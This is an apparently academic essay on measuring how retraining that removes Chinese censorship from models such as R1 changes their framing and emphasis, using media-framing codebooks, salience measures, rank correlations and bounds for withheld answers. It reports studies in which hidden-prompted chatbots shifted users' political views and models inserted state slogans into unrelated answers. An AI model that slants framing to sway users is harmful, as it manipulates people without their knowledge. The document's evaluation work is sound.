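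Matthes and Kohring (2008), in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames*, object to coding whole frames. Coders who have a set of frames in mind tend to fit each text into one of them, so the study may measure the researchers' frames rather than the texts'. Matthes and Kohring instead have coders record small, concrete elements, then use a computer to find the combinations that recur.

They tried this on 1,000 *New York Times* articles about biotechnology. For each of Entman's four functions, they chose elements that a coder could mark as present or absent. The topic and the main actor represented the problem, the actors responsible for risks and benefits represented the cause, and the kinds of risk and benefit represented the moral judgement. The data came from an earlier project and included no direct measure of remedies, so they used each article's overall verdict on biotechnology instead.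 They left out any element found in 5% of articles or fewer.

A program then grouped the articles by hierarchical cluster analysis. Each article starts as its own cluster. At each step, the program merges the two clusters that add least to the variation within clusters when combined, and the researchers stop when a merger would add too much. For the 500 articles from 1992 to 1996, merging four clusters into three raised the measure of variation by 105, from 1,282 to 1,387. Merging three into two would have raised it by 210, so they kept three. They read and named the clusters only after this step. The largest, with 38% of the articles, combined business actors, economic topics and benefits, and they called it "Economic Prospect".

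The articles from 1997 to 2001 formed six clusters. Three were new, including one about genetically modified food, and the method found them without anyone having to predict them. But it requires many texts, and it is not always clear when to stop merging clusters.

### Coding answers from before and after an edit

Matthes and Kohring's frame elements are the best starting point for comparing original and edited models. They include who is blamed and for what, so coding them would reveal a shift from blaming Washington to blaming Beijing. They can also reveal a frame that no one thought to list in advance, and an edit may introduce one.

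An evaluator should adapt the clustering by running it on one subject at a time. In a test set that covers many subjects, the program would probably group answers by subject rather than by frame, with the Tiananmen answers in one cluster and the Taiwan answers in another. Each run should pool both models' answers and include many answers to each question. If the edit only lifted a restriction, the two models' answers to questions that both already answered should fall into the clusters in similar proportions.

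With fewer answers, the evaluator can skip the clustering and compare the elements directly. If 20 of 100 answers from the original model and 55 of 100 from the edited model name the Chinese government as the cause of a dispute, that element has risen by 35 percentage points. The evaluator must count questions the original model already answered separately from those only the edited model answers. A refusal contains no causes, judgements or remedies, so if refusals count as zeros, lifting a restriction will make almost every element rise.

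The Policy Frames Codebook is a useful second measure, especially for spillover, because its dimensions apply equally to Taiwan, taxes and smoking. Semetko and Valkenburg's questions are the quickest of the three to apply, but they are too coarse to show most of the changes that matter here.

The evaluator also has to choose what to code. Matthes and Kohring coded whole articles, although they concede that one article can contain several frames from different people. For model answers, coders can mark elements passage by passage and then record which ones dominate the whole answer. They should note whether the answer adopts each element or attributes it to someone. They should also separately code any reasoning the model writes before its answer, since the two may differ.

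Coders should not know which model wrote an answer, so an evaluator can remove the models' names and shuffle the answers. The same precaution applies to LLM judges. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their verdicts can shift with the stated source of a text. Hiding the names will not always work, because a coder who sees a government slogan may guess that the original model wrote it. Mixing in answers from other models makes guessing harder.

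The evaluator can test the codebook with a technique from news experiments. De Vreese describes experiments in which readers saw articles with the same core facts but different opening and closing paragraphs, which carried the frame. If coders using the codebook cannot tell such articles apart, they are unlikely to detect a real change in an edited model.

Language can affect both how a model frames its answers and how coders read them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* found that Chinese models framed 7.1% of their answers in line with the state when prompted in English and 18.7% when prompted in Chinese. An evaluator should therefore compare the original and edited models within each language. Coders should also read the answers in their original language, because translation can change the frame. For example, the Chinese word *tongyi*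 can be translated as either "unification" or "reunification", and only "reunification" implies that Taiwan and the mainland were once united.

Coders from different countries may also read the same words differently. The network that built Matthes and Kohring's codebook had coders from 12 countries code two English articles. Their agreement score was 0.77 for topics and 0.82 for types of risk, but 0.68 for negative judgements. This suggests that an evaluator should take extra care over the rules for coding moral judgements, though two articles are a very small sample and the exercise did not test translation.

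### Taiwan's independence and Nvidia's share price

Perplexity illustrated its edit of R1 with a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, listed it among "example queries where we remove the censorship", according to Sherwood News' *Perplexity claims to have purged Chinese censorship and propaganda*. According to the technology news site eWeek, the original R1's answer avoided any financial prediction and reinforced China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776's included a detailed financial analysis and a warning that China "might retaliate against U.S. firms like Nvidia" with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

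Coded by Entman's four functions, the two answers as eWeek describes them compare as follows.

| Function | Original R1 | R1 1776 | Would lifting alone explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A challenge to China's claim to Taiwan | A risk to Nvidia's business | Yes, because the question is about Nvidia |
| Cause | None given for a change in the share price | Possible retaliation by China | Partly: an answer needs a cause, but not this one |
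| Moral judgement | Taiwan rightly belongs to China (implied) | None in the quoted line | Yes, if no new judgement took its place |
| Remedy | None reported | None reported | There is no difference to explain |

Most of the change is what anyone would expect from a model that had stopped withholding information, but the cause it gives for a fall in Nvidia's shares remains an open question. Besides Chinese retaliation, the shares might fall because fighting closed the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips, because Washington imposed new export rules, or because the company had relied too heavily on one supplier. Each explanation makes a different party responsible. eWeek quotes only one line of R1 1776's analysis, so the full version may have included them all. If it focused on Chinese retaliation, the original model might have done the same once unrestricted, or the retraining might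 have taught it to. Outsiders cannot check whether retaliation was a regular theme in Perplexity's training answers because, as The Decoder noted, the company has not disclosed their sources.

The word "retaliate" also needs a rule. It makes China the source of the harm but implies that China is responding to something, so two careful coders could easily disagree about whom the sentence blames. The codebook could have them record the actor who does the harm and, separately, any provocation the answer mentions.

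The other two codebooks would show a large change here without capturing the part in doubt. The economic score would rise on Semetko and Valkenburg's questions, and the primary frame in the Policy Frames Codebook would probably move from legality and jurisdiction to economics. But the question put to the model calls for an economic answer. A question such as "Why does Taiwan's status matter?" would be a better test, because it leaves the model to decide what the problem is.

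### Chatbots with a known slant

Coding frames is worthwhile only if a model with a slant frames things differently. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that it does. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, hidden instructions to create a liberal chatbot and a conservative one, and kept a neutral version for comparison. They randomly assigned each of 299 Americans, split about evenly between Republicans and Democrats, to one of the three chatbots without telling them it might be biased.

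In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure political topics, discussed them with the chatbot and gave their opinions again. One topic was usually popular with liberals, such as an old wildlife law, and the other with conservatives, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Fisher and colleagues estimated the effects with ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that fall in ranked steps. For Democrats discussing a conservative topic, the conservative chatbot's coefficient was 0.98, so the odds of a larger conservative shift were about 2.7 (e^0.98) times those with the neutral chatbot. On liberal topics, the conservative chatbot's coefficients were 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans, so the odds were more than four times those with the neutral chatbot.

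The liberal chatbot moved both groups away from conservative topics, with coefficients of −0.85 for Democrats and −0.79 for Republicans. It had no detectable effect on liberal topics, apparently because the neutral chatbot had already moved people in the liberal direction. A "neutral" model may therefore be a poor baseline, since its answers can change opinions too.

In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided a budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. After talking to the liberal one, Republicans raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Only about 54% of the people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and those who did showed no sign of being less influenced.

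Fisher and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the budget conversations for persuasion techniques, such as repetition and appeals to authority, and for frames, using the dimensions that Boydstun, Card and colleagues had developed. They compared the labels with a chi-square test, which measures how far counts depart from what they would be if the groups did not differ. The techniques did not differ significantly (24.5, p = 0.07), but the frames did (86.34, p ≤ 0.001), and each biased chatbot's frames also differed from the neutral one's. The conservative chatbot, for instance, talked more about security. People checked 5% of the labels and judged 96% of those for techniques and 95% of those for frames to be correct.

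This is good evidence that frame coding can detect a slant that a check for manipulative language would miss. But a p-value of 0.07 does not show that the techniques were the same, and a larger study might have found a difference. The budget task also ties frames closely to stances. A chatbot that argues for more money for the police will naturally talk about security, so the frame codes may partly record which department it favoured. Fisher and colleagues are also inconsistent about the liberal chatbot. In their results section, they say that it differed most from the neutral one on fairness and economics, but in their discussion they list economics and health and safety. The experiment cannot show that the frames changed people's minds, because the biased chatbots also argued for a side.

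### Frames in later studies of language models

Later studies use the word "framing" for several things. Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, compared Chinese and Western chatbots and classified the framing of their answers as patriotic, critical, factual or evasive. Patriotic and critical are closer to stances, and evasion is a form of withholding. Zhang's example of a factual answer presents the Communist Party as leading China's economic transformation and cites growth in output and incomes. The figures may well be correct, but the answer also makes a causal claim by crediting the Party with the growth. Zhang also reports a much clearer case of framing, in which Chinese chatbots treated surveillance as a matter of national security and Western ones as a matter of privacy and human rights.

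*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* measured only one category of framing, alignment with the Chinese state. This framing appeared in 12.89% of answers from Chinese models and 3.98% of answers from other models, with the gap concentrated on politically sensitive subjects. Like most of the makers' own tests, this measure can show that an old frame has gone but not what replaced it.

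*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) comes closer to what an evaluator of edited models needs. It argues that stance scores miss bias in how a model presents an issue, and it separately measures frames, sentiment, and the prominence of people and groups. Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, also break frames into components. They labelled news articles about climate change by these storytelling elements and tested whether language models could identify them.

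Another choice is whether to have a model write or classify. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) notes that most research on the politics of language models has the models label texts or fill in questionnaires. It compares how nine models labelled the slant of news with how they framed their own summaries. For an edited model, the written answers matter more, because those are what users read.

Models can also change frames on request. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models for short passages that evoked either a "strict father" or a "nurturing parent", two views of authority that also shape political argument. Human annotators judged that about 90% of GPT-4's passages evoked the requested frame, compared with 55% for Vicuna-7B, a much smaller model. A capable model evidently has several frames available, so an edit could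 change the one it normally uses without teaching it a new one.

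## Salience: what an answer puts first and what it leaves small

If a coder marks frame elements only as present or absent, a cause named in the opening sentence gets the same mark as one named in a closing aside. Most readers will notice the first and may skip the second. According to Entman, placement and repetition are two of the ways a text makes information more salient, and an edit could change both while keeping every element. News researchers have measured prominence since the 1960s, mostly in studies of agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which subjects people consider important.

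### Agenda-setting research

McCombs and Shaw (1972) published the founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much the newspapers, magazines and television news that reached the town covered each issue. Across five broad issues, including foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights, the correlation between coverage and voters' concern was about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw attributed this to readers judging an issue's importance by the amount of information in a story and the story's position.

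The study was small, with a hundred voters and five issues, and it does not show who influenced whom, since editors may have covered what their readers already worried about. Later work strengthened the case. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes the evidence from scores of studies as mixed but positive on the whole, especially for issues that most people do not experience directly, such as foreign policy. In Texas, the share of people who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate was falling. The trend in concern had a correlation of 0.70 with the pattern of newspaper coverage. Most people outside China have little direct experience of Chinese politics, so a model's emphasis may influence them more there than on subjects they know first-hand.

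Researchers who study what they call the second level of agenda-setting rank the attributes of a single issue or person rather than whole issues. Before Spain's 1996 election, for example, a team sorted descriptions of each candidate for prime minister into 15 categories (five kinds of attribute, each positive, negative or neutral). They compared how often each category appeared in the media with how often voters used it. The median correlation was 0.81 for two national newspapers and 0.52 for two national television news services. A study of local elections in Pamplona a year earlier found a less consistent match. For candidates to the provincial parliament, the correlation was 0.57 with one newspaper and 0.27 with the other.

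Two more studies in the review show why an evaluator needs separate scores for salience and stance. In Taipei's 1994 mayoral election, the press had more influence on which qualities voters associated with the candidates than on whether voters rated those qualities favourably. In Germany in 1990, the tabloid *Bild* increased its coverage of the problems of the former East Germany, yet people who read it more came to see those problems as less important, the opposite of what the amount of coverage alone would suggest. The researchers attributed this to the optimistic tone of nearly all the stories.

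Scholars disagree about whether a ranking of attributes is the same as a frame. McCombs treats a frame as a small set of related attributes, while critics reply that an argument such as "guns deter crime" is more than a characteristic of an issue. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this, because coders can identify frames by Entman's four functions, then measure how prominent each element is and do the same for plain attributes such as trade or history.

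### A model's agenda

Newspaper editors choose which subjects to cover, but a model's user usually chooses what the model writes about. The first level of agenda-setting, the choice of subjects, therefore applies to models less easily than the second, the choice of which attributes to emphasize. Any answer longer than a sentence has to put some attributes ahead of others. The first level applies when a prompt leaves the subject open, as in "Suggest ten topics for an essay on modern Asia", or when the model raises a subject the user didn't ask about.

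A model can have an agenda in this sense that nobody planned. McCombs says the same of the media agenda, which "results from countless day-to-day decisions" by journalists rather than from a premeditated goal. So a change in a model's priorities after an edit is not evidence that the people who edited it wanted that change.

Ordinary post-training can change those priorities a great deal. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked eight families of open models for the best solution to the climate crisis, wording the question 64 ways and sampling each version 50 times. They extracted keywords from the answers, grouped them into 48 topics and compared how often base models and post-trained models mentioned each topic. Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy far more often, and nuclear energy, social and political change, and alternative economic systems less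 often. Similarly, when asked about poverty and homelessness, they mentioned universal basic income more often and reform of landlords' practices less often.

One of the largest differences in the study was for renewable energy, with a gap of 3.8 on a log-odds scale between large post-trained models and smaller base models. Peter and colleagues describe this as about 44.7 times more likely, but the multiplier applies to the odds, not the probability. A topic that appeared in 10% of the base models' answers would rise to about 83%, roughly eight times as often. The sample prompts also asked for a "concrete" solution, and post-trained models follow instructions better, so that wording may explain some of the shift from social change to solar panels.

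Even so, this is the most useful design available for testing how an edit changes the topics a model raises. An evaluator could ask the original and edited models the same open questions many times and compare how often each topic comes up. Some questions should be about subjects far from China, to catch spillover.

Personal details in a question can also change what a chatbot emphasises. Geiß (2026) compared chatbots, search engines and news sites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When asked conventional questions, the chatbots emphasised much the same issues and candidates as the news, although they gave the major parties more equal attention. When a question included personal information, such as occupation or ideology, the chatbots shifted to different issues and parties. An evaluator who used only questions without personal details could miss a change that appears only when users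 describe themselves.

Measuring a model's emphasis is easier than deciding whether it is excessive. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked neutral questions, such as which parties were the best, before the 2024 European Parliament election and counted how often the answers mentioned each political family. ChatGPT mentioned radical-right parties more than their poll numbers or past results would predict, but not more than their share of news coverage would. Whether it over-represented them depends on the benchmark. The study collected only 205 chatbot answers across the European and American elections, and did not record whether the mentions were favourable.

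None of these three studies measured whether a model's emphasis changes what users think. But AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports an experiment from March 2026 in which people's opinions shifted after they asked a chatbot for historical facts, even though the facts were correct and nobody had told the chatbot to persuade them. Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, called the effects modest but said they could compound with frequent use. The researchers attribute the shift to subtle framing, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the order in which points appear or the space each one gets.

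### Four measures of prominence

The simplest measure is the share of the text that an answer gives to each attribute. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, provide a precise way to compute it for arguments, and it works equally well for attributes. A coder marks the words that express only one attribute and the clauses that express several at once, and divides the words of each shared clause equally among its attributes. The share is then

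λ = (words on this attribute alone + its portion of shared clauses) / all words in the answer

Suppose a 200-word answer about Taiwan has 40 words about Chinese military exercises alone and another 12 about how the exercises disrupt trade. Half of those 12 words count toward the exercises and half toward trade, so the exercises' share of the answer is (40 + 6)/200, or 0.23.

The second measure is the order of first mention. A coder numbers the attributes in the order they first appear in an answer, and the evaluator averages each attribute's rank over many answers. Attributes that an answer leaves out each get the average of the remaining ranks. If an answer mentions three of five attributes, the two missing ones each get a rank of 4.5.

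*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* measures an actor's prominence in a set of model-written headlines by dividing the mentions of that actor by the mentions of all actors. If a set of answers about Taiwan mentions actors 40 times, and 18 of those mentions are of the Chinese government, the government's prominence is 18/40 = 0.45. Quotations need a separate count because an answer could name Xi Jinping ten times and quote only his critics. The journalism scholar James Tankard's checklist of places to look for a frame, which de Vreese reproduces in *News framing*, includes the choice of sources and quotes as well as opening and concluding paragraphs.

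The fourth measure is whether an attribute still appears when the answer has to be short. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked for answers of at most 50, 100, 150 and 200 words, five times at each length. They called an argument "core" for a model if it appeared in at least half of the answers at every length. Only 13% to 22% of the arguments on their list were core, depending on the model. This measure suits edited models well because if a model keeps a subject in a 50-word answer but drops more relevant ones, that subject has clearly become a priority.

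Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan applied their measures to eight models and 28 debate questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. All eight models, including three from Chinese companies, gave more space to libertarian arguments than to authoritarian ones on social questions, and more to left-wing arguments than to right-wing ones on economic questions. On average, 62.5% of answers to social questions opened with a libertarian argument. The models raised the opening argument only to reject it in 9.6% of answers that opened with an authoritarian argument, compared with 2.0% of those that opened with a libertarian one.

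A model can show this kind of emphasis even if nobody has edited it to change its politics, so only a difference between the original and edited models is evidence about an edit. The results also cover only a fixed list of arguments in English, and the researchers did not assess which arguments were sound. A model could give one side more room because that side has the better evidence.

No measure of the text fully captures what a reader will notice. Entman points out that a single mention in an obscure part of a text can be highly salient to a reader if it fits their existing beliefs. The measures are still suitable for comparing two models.

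### Two neutral answers on Taiwan

The measures above produce a list of attributes in order of prominence for each model. Spearman's rank correlation summarises how far two such lists agree. It runs from 1, when the orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. For n attributes without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an attribute's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

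Suppose the original and edited models both answer the question "What is the dispute over Taiwan about?" Neither takes a side, so coders mark both answers as neutral. Both cover the same five attributes, ranked here by their share of the text.

| Attribute | Rank in original | Rank in edited | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's claim to the island | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| The Chinese civil war | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
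| Taiwan's elections | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Trade across the strait | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Chinese military exercises | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 6(22)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1, which means the two orders are almost unrelated. A test of stance would find no change, even though the original answer is mainly about a territorial claim left over from a civil war and the edited one is mainly about an elected government under military pressure.

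An evaluator shouldn't draw strong conclusions from one such figure. The same model may order its attributes differently each time it answers, so the evaluator should first split the original model's answers at random into two halves and correlate the halves. If they correlate at 0.9 with each other and at −0.1 with the edited model's answers, the edit has changed the emphasis. If they correlate at only 0.2 with each other, most of the difference may be chance. With only five attributes, two random orderings correlate at 0.9 or higher about once in 24 tries, so a high figure from a single question is weak evidence that nothing changed. Evaluators need longer lists or many questions.

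The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences. If all five attributes took up between 18% and 22% of each answer, adding or cutting a few words could reverse their order. The evaluator should therefore report the shares as well as the ranks.

Even a real reordering may come from lifting a restriction alone. In this example, Beijing's claim, the civil war and trade appear in the same relative order in both answers, and the whole change comes from the elections and the military exercises moving to the top. If the original model's training had made it play down those two subjects, lifting that restriction would raise them and leave the other three in order. One check is to remove any restricted attributes from the lists and correlate what remains. A low correlation would be harder to explain by lifting. A high correlation would count against a new viewpoint only for the remaining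 attributes, since the edit could still have pushed the elections and exercises further up than lifting alone would.

### When a forbidden subject becomes more prominent

Lifting a restriction necessarily makes the forbidden subject more salient, because a refusal gives it no space. This should also happen in answers to questions that don't ask about the subject directly. For example, a summary of Chinese history since 1949 that used to skip from the reforms of the early 1980s to the boom of the 1990s should now mention the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, because an informed summary would. Evaluators who treated every increase in salience as evidence of an installed viewpoint would therefore misjudge every successful edit.

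An increase in mentions of the crackdown is suspicious when the question gives no reason for them, as with a request for a dumpling recipe, a spreadsheet formula or a history of the Portuguese navy. If the edited model regularly brings up the crackdown in such answers and the original did not, the edit has added emphasis, because the original had nothing to withhold there. Offers at the end of an answer count too, such as a recipe that ends with "Would you like to know what Beijing doesn't want you to read?"

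Cases between the history summary and the recipe are harder to judge. A three-day itinerary for Beijing will probably include Tiananmen Square, and many guidebooks give a line to what happened there, so one sentence would be normal but a paragraph under each day would not. A 300-word summary of Chinese history since 1949 that spends 150 words on the spring of 1989 probably gives it too much space, even if every word is accurate. The length test helps here. If the edited model keeps the crackdown in a 50-word history of modern China but drops Mao Zedong and the economic reforms, the crackdown has displaced topics that most historians would consider more central.

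Before anyone sees an answer, the evaluator should have people sort the prompts by whether an informed answer must mention the restricted subject, might reasonably mention it, or has no reason to. This keeps the results from influencing these judgements. Mentions should rise on prompts that call for the subject and stay close to zero on unrelated prompts. Where a mention is optional, people can also agree in advance how much space would be reasonable.

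Testing with unrelated prompts requires many answers, because unprompted mentions may be rare. If none of 1,000 answers mentions the subject, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A keyword search can pick out candidates, but a person should read them. A search for "Tiananmen" can also return directions to a metro station, and it can miss a Chinese answer that refers to the crackdown only as "June Fourth".

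Besides the original model, this test needs a baseline from several models that never had the restriction, run on the same prompts. The original may have avoided the subject even where most models would mention it in passing, so a rise from 0 mentions in 1,000 answers to 3 may be a return to normal. If the unrestricted models mention the subject in 2 to 5 answers per 1,000, an edited model that mentions it in 4 is within the normal range. If the edited model mentions it in 60, retraining has added an emphasis on the subject.

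There is little research on what models bring up unasked. The closest work concerns language-model agents that write their own posts on a social network. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found 46 topics in the character descriptions given to the agents and 89 in their posts. Some popular topics closely followed the descriptions, but others were new, and hostile discussion of humans was the seventh most popular topic overall. This suggests that models develop topics beyond those in their instructions. But a topic may have spread from one agent to another, which would not happen when a single user asks a model for a recipe.

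The makers' political tests of edited models mostly used prompts on sensitive subjects, where mentioning those subjects is usually appropriate, so they could not have detected a model that also mentions them where they are irrelevant. Perplexity built its training set around some 300 censored topics, and a model trained on thousands of answers about Tiananmen and Taiwan might start to bring them up in response to unrelated questions. Anyone with enough computing power can check by running R1 1776 and the original R1 on a thousand ordinary questions and counting how often each mentions the censored topics.

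## The comparison answer: what the model would have said unrestricted

Comparing two models' framing and emphasis requires an answer from each. Suppose the original model refuses to explain the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and the edited model explains them and blames Beijing. Whether the edit revealed that view or added it depends on what the original would have said if its developer had never trained it to refuse. That comparison answer is missing for every question that only the edited model answers.

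### Patients who die before the measurement

Medical statisticians face a similar problem. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, considers a drug trial that measures patients' quality of life after two years. Some patients die before then and so have no quality of life to measure. The drug may affect who survives, so comparing survivors who took it with survivors who did not may not isolate its effect on quality of life.

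Rubin uses a method called principal stratification, which he and Constantine Frangakis introduced in 2002. It groups patients by whether they would live with the drug and whether they would live without it. In Rubin's invented example, 20% of patients would live either way, 40% would live only with the drug, 20% would live only without it, and 20% would die either way. Among those who would live either way, the drug raises average quality of life from 700 to 900. Only these patients would have a quality of life both with and without the drug, so this gain of 200 is the only effect on quality of life that has a definite value.

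Simply comparing survivors gives the wrong direction for the drug's effect. Treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors 750, largely because the drug keeps many very ill people alive.

Questions fall into the same four groups: those both models answer, those only the edited model answers, those only the original answers, and those neither answers. Comparing all of one model's answers with all of the other's repeats the mistake of comparing survivors. If an edit only lifts a restriction, there should be no questions that only the original answers, but there may be some. Microsoft's edit of R1, for instance, also taught the model to refuse harmful requests more often.

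Evaluators can ask both models the same question, but no patient can both take a drug and not take it, so doctors don't know for certain which patients would have lived either way. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* criticises the method for describing an "unknown subset of the population" and relying on assumptions that no experiment could refute. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes a common one, that the treatment kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. Evaluators don't need such assumptions, but they should ask each model the question several times, since a model may refuse once and answer the next time.

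### Two edits with the same totals

Suppose an evaluator asks the original and edited models the same 100 questions about the Chinese government, and coders mark each answer as critical, balanced or favourable. The original model answers 40 questions and withholds 60, while the edited model answers all 100. The table shows two ways the edited model could reach the same totals. Each cell lists the numbers of critical, balanced and favourable answers, in that order.

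| | 40 already answered | 60 newly answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10, 20, 10 | none | 10, 20, 10 |
| Edited model, Case A | 10, 20, 10 | 35, 20, 5 | 45, 40, 15 |
| Edited model, Case B | 22, 14, 4 | 23, 26, 11 | 45, 40, 15 |

In both cases the share of critical answers rises from 25% (10 of 40) to 45%. An evaluator who counted each refusal as a balanced answer would report a larger rise, from 10% to 45%. Rubin warns against the equivalent step in medicine, scoring death as a quality of life of zero, because doing so mixes a value judgement with the facts.

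In Case A, the edited model answers the 40 questions exactly as the original did, so the whole rise in critical answers comes from the 60 questions the original did not answer. The editors may have trained the model to criticise Beijing. But the original's developer may have restricted those subjects because frank answers would embarrass the government, in which case lifting the restriction would itself produce a high share of critical answers.

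In Case B, critical answers to the 40 questions rise from 10 to 22, and favourable ones fall from 10 to 4. The original model withheld nothing on those questions, so the change cannot be explained by the model no longer withholding answers. Only Case B shows a shift where nothing had been withheld, and a maker who published only the totals would hide it.

### What the missing answers could have been

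Economists who study surveys often handle missing answers by working out the lowest and highest results that those answers could produce. As Horowitz and Manski (1995) put it, nonresponse rules out an exact figure unless one makes untestable assumptions, but it doesn't rule out bounds. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general formula. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions, and a share *p* of those answers are critical, then the share of critical answers it would have given to all the questions lies between

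*pa* and *pa* + (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.25, so the original's unrestricted share lies between 10%, if none of the withheld answers would have been critical, and 70%, if all of them would have been.

The edited model's 45% is well inside that range, so it doesn't show whether the edit changed the critical share. The edit could have raised that share by as much as 35 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 25. The other totals are also inconclusive. The original's balanced share could have been anywhere from 20% to 80% and its favourable share anywhere from 10% to 70%, and the edited model's 40% and 15% fall inside those ranges.

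The distance between the bounds always equals the share of answers withheld. R1 answered 30.7% of Microsoft's prompts, so the bounds for any stance on them would be about 69 percentage points apart. The original model gave censored replies to 98 of the 113 questions on Interpretic's test, so the bounds there would be about 87 points apart. A more heavily restricted model's own answers therefore reveal less about what an edit did.

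Assumptions can narrow the bounds. The strongest common one is that the missing answers resemble the visible ones, which would put the original's unrestricted share at exactly 25% and make 45% look like an installed viewpoint. But developers do not choose restricted subjects at random. A more believable assumption is that the original would have criticised Beijing on withheld questions at least as often as it did on the others. That adds at least 15 critical answers and raises the lower bound to 25%, but 45% is still inside the range. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". The visible answers cannot refute either assumption, because both are about the missing ones.

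A comparison answer may not be missing in the ordinary sense. A person who skips a survey question usually has an opinion, but a patient who has died has no quality of life to measure. A withheld answer falls between these cases because nobody built the unrestricted version of the model, and its developer could have built it in more than one way. An evaluator who takes the strict view should draw conclusions only from the 40 questions. That is a safer basis for accusing a maker of installing a viewpoint, but it leaves out the answers most people want an edited model for.

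### The spillover test

The difference between Case A and Case B suggests a test that needs no comparison answers. An edit that only lifts a restriction changes only what the original model withheld, so the edited model should give the same answers as the original to questions that the original answered in full, apart from random variation between attempts. If those answers change systematically, the edit did more than lift a restriction.

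To measure random variation, the evaluator can put the questions to the original twice and see how many answers change. The evaluator should also record changes question by question, because the totals can conceal a lot. Critical answers in Case B rose by 12. If 12 answers became critical and none stopped being critical, chance alone would produce so lopsided a result about once in 2,000 tests. If 22 became critical and all 10 of the original critical answers changed to something else, chance would do so about once in 20. (Both figures come from a sign test, which asks how often a fair coin would split the changed answers so unevenly.)

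It is harder to find questions that the original model answered in full. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) describes a test in which four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party". The test ran each question once per language through a service that may add its own instructions, so the downloadable weights might behave differently.

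An evaluator might reasonably have picked the Australian question, believing that nobody had restricted it. If an edited model then answered it normally, the evaluator would count the removal of a slogan as spillover. Questions about food, geography and culture are safer, unless they concern Taiwan. Qwen began an answer about Taiwanese cuisine by declaring the island "an inalienable part of China".

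*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) provides direct evidence of this problem. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, compared two open-weight models with versions that other developers had altered to remove refusals, without training on new answers. The models judged 22 pairs of statements, mostly about Taiwan and the events of 1989. Each model received a score from −1, for consistently accepting Beijing's position, to +1, for consistently accepting the position of Taiwan's government or the documented record.

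The edited version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored between 0.25 and 0.38 higher than the original on the pairs about Taiwan and 1989, depending on the language and script. The original had given a yes or no to nearly all of these statements, so they would have counted as already answered in a simple tally, but nobody had written new answers for the edited model to learn. The most likely explanation is that removing refusals also removed part of an official script. The original used a phrase such as "an inalienable part of China" near the start of 160 of 243 longer replies, and the edited version did so in 85.

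Ko's pairs about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea make a cleaner test. Both versions of Qwen scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on them, so the edit barely affected subjects far from the restriction. But those statements were easy, and a model that already scores near the top of the scale has little room to improve. A spillover test should use questions that are far from the restricted subjects but open enough to show a change of viewpoint.

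Results for the other model in Ko's study, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, show how a single question can mislead. After the edit, its probability of answering yes when asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan was part of the People's Republic rose from 0.42 to 0.60. In a small pilot, Ko had taken this change as evidence that the original's training had masked a view favourable to Beijing. But the probability of a yes to "Is Taiwan a country?" also rose, from 0.22 to 0.51. The edited model had become more likely to say yes to both sides, and its overall score moved by no more than 0.06. Paired statements reveal this tendency, as would questions that can't be answered with yes or no.

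### Political training and unrelated answers

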